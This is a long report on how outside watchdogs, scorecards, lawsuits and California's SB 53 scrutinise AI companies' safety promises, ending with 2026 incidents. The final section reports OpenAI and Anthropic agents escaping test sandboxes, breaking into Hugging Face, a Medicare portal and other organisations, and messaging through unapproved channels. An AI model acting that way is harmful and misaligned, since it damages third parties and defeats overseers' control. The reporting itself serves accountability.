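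People inside a company don't always know more than outsiders. Altman, rather than OpenAI, owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to deposition testimony quoted by Rude Vulture, a small online outlet, board members learned this only after one of them, Adam D'Angelo, attended a gathering where entrepreneurs and investors asked him about possible conflicts of interest. Yet Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund* shows that an outsider could confirm Altman's ownership from a form that investment advisers file with the authorities. Nongaap also found a California business filing from April 2023 that named an obscure company as manager of the fund's general partner. A patient reader of public filings could thus have told OpenAI's directors that their chief executive owned the fund, though only the testimony revealed that they hadn't known.

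Discovery also has limits as evidence. Each side chooses exhibits that help it win, and this case was mostly about money and OpenAI's founding promises, not the quality of its safety tests. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. That verdict did not settle whether the documents, which are public, prove Musk's central accusation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* describes the verdict as advisory to the judge.

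Outside groups could still use evidence from the trial. On 6 May, while the trial was going on, a coalition of labour, charitable and civic organisations asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) gives the coalition's reasons, including text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives that the coalition thought raised doubts about the board's independence. *The OpenAI Files* had done much the same work, but the coalition used evidence that OpenAI had not chosen to release and that was available only because a billionaire had paid for the lawsuit.

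### A group with one employee

The Midas Project could not have afforded such a case. Johnston started it in about March 2024 after working for two nonprofits, the Humane League and the Good Food Institute. In a funding application late that year, the Midas Project said it had spent less than $25,000 so far, had about $50,000 in the bank or in pending grants, and could continue for about a year. Johnston was the only full-time employee, and another $30,000 would have let him hire a second.

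The Midas Project's biggest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* lists Jaan Tallinn as the source of the money. He was also one of SaferAI's main funders, so two of the four main watchdog projects have depended partly on the same donor. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from the companies it monitors and money from their leaders. The Files' publishers also said they had received no support from Musk, xAI or any other competitor of OpenAI.

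Johnston admitted that the group had no strong record of changing companies' safety practices. When it campaigned for an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities, the company only published an acceptable use policy. He wrote that some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support because it carried legal and reputational risks. Less than a year later, OpenAI showed that the legal risk was real.

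### The subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man brought legal papers to Johnston's home. Johnston was away, and his roommate messaged him about the visit. Field reported that OpenAI had hired Smoking Gun Investigations to deliver two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case. OpenAI sent these while preparing its defence against Musk.

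OpenAI asked who funded the Midas Project, how much each donor had given and when. It also asked for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes Johnston as saying the company wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". OpenAI also demanded information about his contacts with congressional offices and possible investors and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, with journalists.

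OpenAI subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits: Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. It had therefore subpoenaed groups behind two of the four main watchdog projects, the Files and the AI Safety Index. The Tech Oversight Project had released the Files jointly with Johnston but had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 2025.

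Some of the demands had little obvious connection to Musk. OpenAI asked Encode for documents about SB 53, including the bill's possible effect on OpenAI. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that California's governor had vetoed, and about a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas after Encode's Nathan Calvin described his publicly in October. Kwon said OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor trying to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had filed a brief against the restructuring in Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was supporting the group. Kwon said the other groups had also appeared to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, he added that sheriff's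 deputies routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had only sent comments on SB 53, not opposed it.

OpenAI could legitimately ask whether Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack it, since that could have affected how a court or the public saw their claims. Kwon also pointed out that the Midas Project had appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, which supports Kwon on the timing, since Musk first sued in February 2024, but the coincidence is weak evidence of a connection. Johnston said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, would gladly have said so if asked, and had criticised xAI even more harshly than OpenAI.

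The scope of the demands is much harder to defend. OpenAI could have asked whether Musk funded the Midas Project without asking about every donor and former employee. Johnston told Field that he didn't mind the question about Musk and that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said it was "really hard" to see how proof that Musk had funded the groups would be relevant to the lawsuit. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

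A judge had doubts as well. The court had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's attempt to acquire the company and his past plans for it, but in August the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much evidence OpenAI was trying to obtain.

Lawyers told Johnston that the requests were unreasonable and that he didn't have to hand over everything. By October 2025 he had avoided doing so, at least for the time being. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month. There is no known later order forcing him to produce the rest, and OpenAI is not known to have shown that Musk funded the group.

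### What the subpoenas cost

The Midas Project's confidential sources faced the greatest danger. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the private conversations behind the Files and private information about people who had signed an open letter to the company. Former employees may still own equity in OpenAI or want to work in the industry, and some may have spoken only because Johnston promised not to name them. A newspaper usually has lawyers to defend such a promise, but Johnston had to find a lawyer after the papers arrived.

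There is no public evidence that a source was exposed or stopped talking because of the subpoenas, but fear of OpenAI among its former staff is easier to document. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile of the company's chief global affairs officer, draws on interviews with 18 people, including former OpenAI employees. Many of her sources asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. She doesn't link this fear to the subpoenas, but people who are already afraid have good reason to avoid a watchdog whose files OpenAI has tried to obtain.

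The damage to Johnston's group, the Midas Project, was more immediate. When he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He said the subpoena had made the group "uninsurable" and called this another way of limiting speech. OpenAI may not have intended this, but without insurance, the next legal demand could cost the group more than it earns in a year. Free legal help saved Encode thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars.

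The episode also took time and attention. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were discussing the subpoenas instead of the restructuring. But OpenAI's tactics brought the Midas Project more publicity than a group of its size would normally get, and even the head of OpenAI's mission alignment team criticised the company over them.

Johnston later accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework under SB 53, and in 2026 he began to investigate political spending. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how he caught Build American AI, an advocacy group, paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Its sister organisation, the industry-funded campaign group Leading the Future, said a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. This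 was original reporting rather than compilation, but outsiders could find traces of the public influence campaign, which they could not do for the conversations inside OpenAI that the Files relied on.

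## Checking whether companies kept their promises

Johnston based his accusation under SB 53 on checking whether OpenAI had done something it said it would do. Such checks add what is missing from the work of SaferAI's scorers, who rate only the promises. They also hold a company to its own standard, which makes the results harder to dismiss as the opinion of campaigners.

A checker first has to turn the promise into a statement that could prove false. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which let its restructuring go ahead, gave the company a year to add a director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company against this agreement, notes that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, several weeks before the deadline. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum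 requirements but not the intent, because nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards. People can argue indefinitely about the intent, unlike the appointment date and the number of shared directors, which anyone can confirm.

Next the checker looks for public evidence, and often finds none. If a company promised to publish a document, the absence of one shows that it broke the promise. But a lack of public evidence doesn't show whether a company kept a promise to guard its models against theft, and the checker still has to enter a mark. Suppose a company made ten promises, visibly kept six, visibly broke one and left no evidence about the other three. It scores 60% if the checker counts those three as broken, 75% if they get half marks, and 86% if they are left out.

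### Scoring many companies at once

Researchers tried part of this method before any of the main watchdog projects existed. In October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier labs. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with the recommendations in a rapid review. Stein-Perlman, who launched AI Lab Watch about six months later, was a co-author.

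The team of 15 gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if the policy might meet it and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. OpenAI scored one point less than Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Anthropic's score of 82% doesn't show exactly what share of the practices it was meeting, because a "maybe" earned half marks. The company could have reached that total by clearly meeting only 27 practices, or 64% of the list, and possibly meeting the other 15. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices.

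Companies lost points for practices their policies didn't mention. Amazon lost marks because it did not mention risk management or commit to outside audits. Anthropic lost most of its marks on data, apparently because it thought the government was asking about users' data rather than training data in general, so those lost marks are little evidence of how it collects training data. The companies also hadn't promised to follow the 42 practices, so a low score meant that a policy had gaps, not that a company had broken a promise.

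Seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to secure their models and to earn the public's trust. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assesses how well the companies kept these promises.

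The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the study in *Lab Behavior & Industry*. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group about 45%. The lowest score, 17%, is outside both groups' ranges, so it appears to be Apple's, although the summary lists Apple as not fully assessed. Without Apple, the average would be about 56%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies at 0% | Highest score |
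|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Third-party reporting of problems | 34% | 8 of 16 | OpenAI, 100% |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 | Google, 85% |
| Red teaming | 62% | 3 of 16 | OpenAI, 100% |
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 | Several, 100% |

These scores are based on what companies disclosed, so they partly measure how much each company disclosed. It is hard to believe that eleven technology companies had no protection for their models. More likely, most of them had published nothing about it that the scorers could credit. If so, the study counted a lack of disclosure as a failure, as the British review had done.

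That choice is defensible when a company has promised to earn public trust, since it can hardly do so in secret. But the 53% average then means that companies had shown they kept about half of their promises, not that they broke the rest.

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any the industry had at the time, and the White House reworded this limit in September. A company whose models never exceeded that level could also argue that some of its promises had never taken effect.

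### Lapses that anyone can see

Promises to publish are much easier to check. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model card it had promised, outsiders could see that the card was missing without a source inside the company.

According to Longterm Wiki, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, published a six-page version three weeks later, and produced a detailed report only in late June. For about three months, users couldn't read about the model's safety tests in any detail. AI governance experts called the short version "meager" and "worrisome", and sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour international commitments. Critics could make the case against Google with only the release date, the dates of the documents and the text of the promise.

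A missing card doesn't show that the company skipped the tests. xAI and Google may have run every test they had planned and been slow to write up the results. Companies can also dispute whether a promise applies. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model, so the argument became about what "frontier" means.

The Midas Project has tracked how companies followed through on the promises they made at the Seoul summit. It has separately tracked changes to their published policies, including unannounced ones. The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework, which Z.ai and Mistral still had not done by mid-2026. It is harder to judge whether a published framework properly fulfills the promise, because its thresholds may be too loose to matter.

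Someone has to save a copy of a company's policy and compare it with later versions to catch unannounced edits, because the company's own changelog may be incomplete. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 without mentioning the removal in the changelog.

A company is free to revise a voluntary policy, so an edit like this may not break any promise. But it changes the standard outsiders use to judge the company's later conduct. Someone who reads only the current version may conclude that the company is keeping all its promises, even if it dropped one it was about to break.

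None of this helps outsiders check the security of model weights. Until somebody steals a model, they have only the company's description of its security, and they might not learn of a theft if the thief is careful. Employees on the security team could say whether the description is true.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Many promises fall between these extremes, because outsiders can read the wording but see only some of the relevant facts. The Midas Project's first accusation under SB 53 was about such a promise.

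OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that Altman had called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The rating meant, in effect, that OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding to make serious cyberattacks easier, especially automated or large-scale ones.

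As Nolan describes the framework, a high cybersecurity rating requires safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. These differ from the filters that stop a customer from using a model to attack someone. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place before the release, and that it had therefore broken a plan it was now legally bound to follow.

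OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards.

Such a rule makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking but soon loses track of its task without supervision is less likely to do great damage on its own. But that does not show that the company had adopted the rule. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card, which was published with the model that needed the clarification.

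Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the previous year, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria unclear to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that "proxy evaluations" had not shown long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Proxy evaluations measure related abilities instead, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new model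 lacked long-range autonomy.

This reply casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because the leading model on a benchmark may still be well below the level at which OpenAI would worry. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) adds to the doubt by promoting the model as able to take on long-running tasks that involve research, tools and complex execution. But it also says that users can steer the model while it works, and doing a long task under supervision is different from long-range autonomy.

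A careful reading of the framework could settle much of this. If the safeguards depend only on the cyber rating, the model's autonomy is irrelevant and OpenAI needed them in place before release. OpenAI reportedly argued that the safeguards weren't required, rather than that it had them. On this reading, the public evidence for a breach is strong, although only OpenAI knows exactly which protections it was using.

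If the safeguards depend on both conditions, the public evidence isn't enough to settle the question. An investigator would need the full results of the proxy tests, the result that would have counted as long-range autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for its judgment. Drafts and emails from before the release could also show how OpenAI's staff had understood the clause, and a current or former employee might know. If staff had always read it as requiring both conditions, the company had drafted the rule badly, but if that reading first appeared when the model was ready to ship, it would look much more like an excuse.

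### Missing risk levels

A later accusation by the Midas Project relied less on interpretation. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments and had not done so, according to a September report by Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

The commitment comes from a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the dispute, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each danger gets a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July)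 or GPT-6 Astra (September).

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulators' requirements.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older framework. It is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess that as a separate risk. A company with two overlapping frameworks can also answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other.

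This accusation is easier to check than the one about autonomy because anyone can search a system card for a missing risk level. OpenAI may have assigned the levels privately, which would keep a promise to assess the models but not a promise to publish the results. However, according to the law firm O'Melveny, the law requires large developers to include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment in the report they publish with a model. OpenAI could still argue that its existing cards contain one.

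### What the attorney general has done

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. When Nolan asked in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of mid-November 2026, there is no known public enforcement action over that model or the missing risk levels.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He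 sued OpenAI on 16 November.

California sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 allows far larger penalties. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute could in principle support a claim under it.

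The state's argument nevertheless resembles the Midas Project's. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, then failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

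### What a law adds

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now a group as small as the Midas Project can point to a particular clause, say what the company failed to do and ask the state to act.

But the Midas Project can't use SB 53 to demand OpenAI's test results, and it can't make the attorney general take up a complaint. Some reports required by the law also go to the state instead of the public. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, where outsiders can see least. The state needs technical staff to judge these assessments. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

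The power to investigate doesn't guarantee answers either. The California Department of Justice complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is OpenAI's own count, not a tally of confirmed attacks, but no framework or scorecard would have revealed it.

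Outsiders can also bring their own lawsuits under other laws. On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If such a case reaches discovery, the groups could obtain internal documents, as Musk's lawyers did.

The law may also make future promises vaguer, because if regulators punish companies for breaking precise commitments, cautious lawyers will advise against making them. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company chooses its own plan and may change it as needed. California could reduce the temptation to be vague by setting minimum contents for a framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked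 the state in August to strengthen the law.

Bonta's office has asked anyone with information relevant to its case to come forward, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's current and former employees are the most likely to have such information.

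## How far the scorecards agree

The public can check the scorecards against one another, though not against the internal information that Bonta is asking for. If several groups independently ranked the companies in the same order, that would be some reason to trust the ranking. Three scorecards from 2025 cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, Stein-Perlman's scorecard on AI Lab Watch, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), in which experts grade public documents and survey answers.

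All three scorecards put Anthropic first. They put the same company ahead in seven of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. In each of the other three pairs, one scorecard differs from the other two. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, and the Index puts xAI ahead of Meta.

### Calculating the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. With five companies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd² / 20.

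| Company | Index: rank (score) | SaferAI: rank (score) | AI Lab Watch: rank (score) | d², Index and SaferAI | d², Index and AI Lab Watch | d², SaferAI and AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.08) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
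| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | | | | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Rank correlation | | | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

These high figures are weak evidence of agreement because they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking. A random ranking would therefore reach 0.7 about one time in nine, and 0.8 about one time in fifteen.

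Small differences in score also have a large effect. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point in SaferAI's ratings, which is too little to mean anything given the inconsistencies in the paper. If the two companies changed places, both of SaferAI's correlations would rise to 0.9. xAI's lead over Meta in the Index is just as fragile. Averaging the published letter grades for the six domains gives an exact tie, because xAI's better grade for information sharing cancels out its worse grade for current harms. The lead of 0.07 comes from fractions that the letter grades don't show. However, the five companies ranked in the same order in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

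A full comparison for 2026 isn't possible because Stein-Perlman's scores stop in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but SaferAI's latest known scores are those in the paper. In the 2026 Index, Meta overtook xAI and the other three companies kept their places. This order has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the older scorecards. The correlation rose only because Meta and xAI, both low-scoring companies, swapped places, and xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey by then.

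### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The scorecards disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scores them almost equally, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score.

Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each project counts. SaferAI's scorers reward explicit promises, and on some subjects Meta makes more of them, while Google DeepMind leaves more to its own discretion. For example, Meta commits to mapping the steps by which a model could cause a catastrophe and describes scenarios such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network. Meta scored 41% for this, the highest mark of the twelve companies, while Google DeepMind got no more than 29%. Meta also promises more about monitoring its models after release.

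Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch comes mostly from its scores for risk assessment and safety research. After weighting, these two categories account for about 11.5 points of the 16-point gap between the companies.

SaferAI's history fits this explanation. Chow reported that its broader 2024 ratings placed Google DeepMind above Meta. Meta moved ahead after SaferAI began rating only frameworks. But Meta had not published a framework in 2024, so the new framework may explain part of the change.

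Stelling and colleagues conclude that the scorecards complement one another rather than conflict. That is convincing for AI Lab Watch but less so for the Index, which has a domain solely for safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute based that domain on SaferAI's indicators, yet its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, the reverse of SaferAI's order.

One likely reason is that the institute's reviewers could mark a framework down for weak content, which SaferAI's method largely ignores. The institute credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but said the company had set the trigger for safeguards too high. The reviewers gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+ for their frameworks in the summer of 2025, and by July 2026 Google DeepMind had a C and Meta a C-. Both companies revised their frameworks in this period, so it is hard to say how much of the change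 in grades came from the reviewers.

### A comparison with sustainability ratings

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for much longer. Commercial agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and fund managers use the ratings to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 firms. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The agencies agreed least about governance, where the average was 0.30.

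Credit ratings, by contrast, have a correlation of 99%. Berg and colleagues point out that credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and can work from mature accounting standards. ESG raters have no agreed definition of good performance and depend heavily on voluntary reports. People who rate AI companies on safety are in much the same position.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

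- **Scope** (38%): agencies cover different subjects. One may consider a firm's lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement** (56%): agencies cover the same subject but judge it by different indicators. One may assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Weight** (6%): agencies attach different importance to the same subject.

The AI scorecards seem to disagree mainly because they cover different things. SaferAI leaves out the tests and research that give Google DeepMind most of its lead on AI Lab Watch, and AI Lab Watch has no categories that match the Index's grades for current harms and company governance. Differences in measurement also contribute, as the opposite verdicts on Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks show.

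Weight probably matters least. Equal weights would barely change AI Lab Watch's results, though Meta and xAI would tie. Weights can still change the order of labs with similar scores. If SaferAI raised risk treatment from 25% to 35% of the total and reduced its other three dimensions equally, Google DeepMind would pass Meta. These conclusions rest on a few cases, since nobody is known to have sorted the AI scorecards' indicators into common categories, as Berg and colleagues did for ESG ratings.

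Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a firm that does well in one category tends to do well in the same agency's other categories. After they allowed for the firm and the category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The Index could have a similar effect, since a reviewer who thinks Google DeepMind is generally more careful than Meta might judge DeepMind's framework more generously. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't test this.

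Berg and colleagues calculated their correlations from scores, not ranks. Doing the same for the five AI companies gives 0.83 for the Index and SaferAI, 0.96 for the Index and AI Lab Watch, and 0.72 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. All three are above the highest ESG figure, but this doesn't show that the AI scorecards are more reliable, because with only five companies, Anthropic's high scores and xAI's low ones are enough to produce a strong correlation even if the scorers disagree about the other three.

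### Shared sources

Even close agreement would be weaker confirmation than it looks, because the three projects did not work independently. The Index has borrowed SaferAI's evidence as well as its four dimensions. Two of the Index's evidence sheets from summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), contain detailed criteria like SaferAI's with percentage marks already filled in. For risk identification, Meta has 33% and Google DeepMind has 17%. Any grader who used these sheets saw another set of marks before choosing a letter grade.

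The institute also used Stein-Perlman's tracker of companies' safety research for its existential safety grades, adding later papers and companies he had not covered. SaferAI drew on his work too. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch's observation that Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of its framework but removed from the final version.

This borrowing doesn't seem to determine the Index's order, which stays nearly the same without the grades for safety frameworks and existential safety. The remaining Winter 2025 letter grades average about 2.9 for Anthropic, 2.5 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI tied at 1.0.

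A more serious problem is that all three projects rely on what the companies write about themselves. If a company overstated its protection against theft in a framework and repeated the claim in a system card and a survey answer, it could earn undeserved credit from all three. Their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

The projects also all focus on extreme risks, which influences what they assess. If they all missed the same danger, their scorecards could still agree closely about which companies were safest, and the people running them might never notice the omission.

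### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree with one another without being right about how safe a company is. For example, a company's score might depend on its real safety, how much it discloses, and the scorer's own quirks, all unrelated to one another. If disclosure accounted for 60% of the variation in scores and the other two for 20% each, two scorecards would have a correlation of 0.8, because both reflect safety and disclosure. But each scorecard's correlation with real safety would be only the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45.

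Now suppose that real safety accounts for 80% of the variation, quirks for 20%, and disclosure for none. The scorecards would again correlate at 0.8 with each other, but each would now correlate at about 0.9 with real safety. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell these two cases apart.

The percentages are invented, and the first case may be too pessimistic, since companies with good practices have more reason to describe them. But disclosure clearly affects the real scores. Meta, for example, could have earned a higher mark on AI Lab Watch by publishing its Llama 4 test results, without making its models any safer.

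Making the scorecards more alike wouldn't solve this. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, give firms something to manipulate and discourage research into better measures. They still think the existing ratings contain useful information, especially about stock returns. The differences between the AI scorecards are also informative, and a single combined score would hide them. For example, Meta is level with Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings and far behind it on AI Lab Watch, which shows that Meta makes fairly detailed promises but publishes much less testing and research.

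Checking the scorecards' accuracy would require evidence that the companies did not choose to publish. Credit ratings can eventually be compared with which borrowers defaulted, but AI safety has no such regular test. The nearest substitute is an incident that reveals how a company's safeguards worked in practice.

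## What the incidents of 2026 showed outsiders had missed

In the summer of 2026, several incidents came to light in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores in that summer's AI Safety Index.

### Who found out first

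| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | July at the latest | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages through unapproved channels in training | From May | Early August at the latest | Early August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents get into an Australian Medicare portal | June | August, by OpenAI's account | August at the earliest | OpenAI |
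| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents compromise the company's own systems | Continued after 13 July | Early August at the latest | Early August | OpenAI |

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

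Anthropic disclosed a case of its own, in which its Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off and then got into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three organisations were involved and that the tests went back to April.

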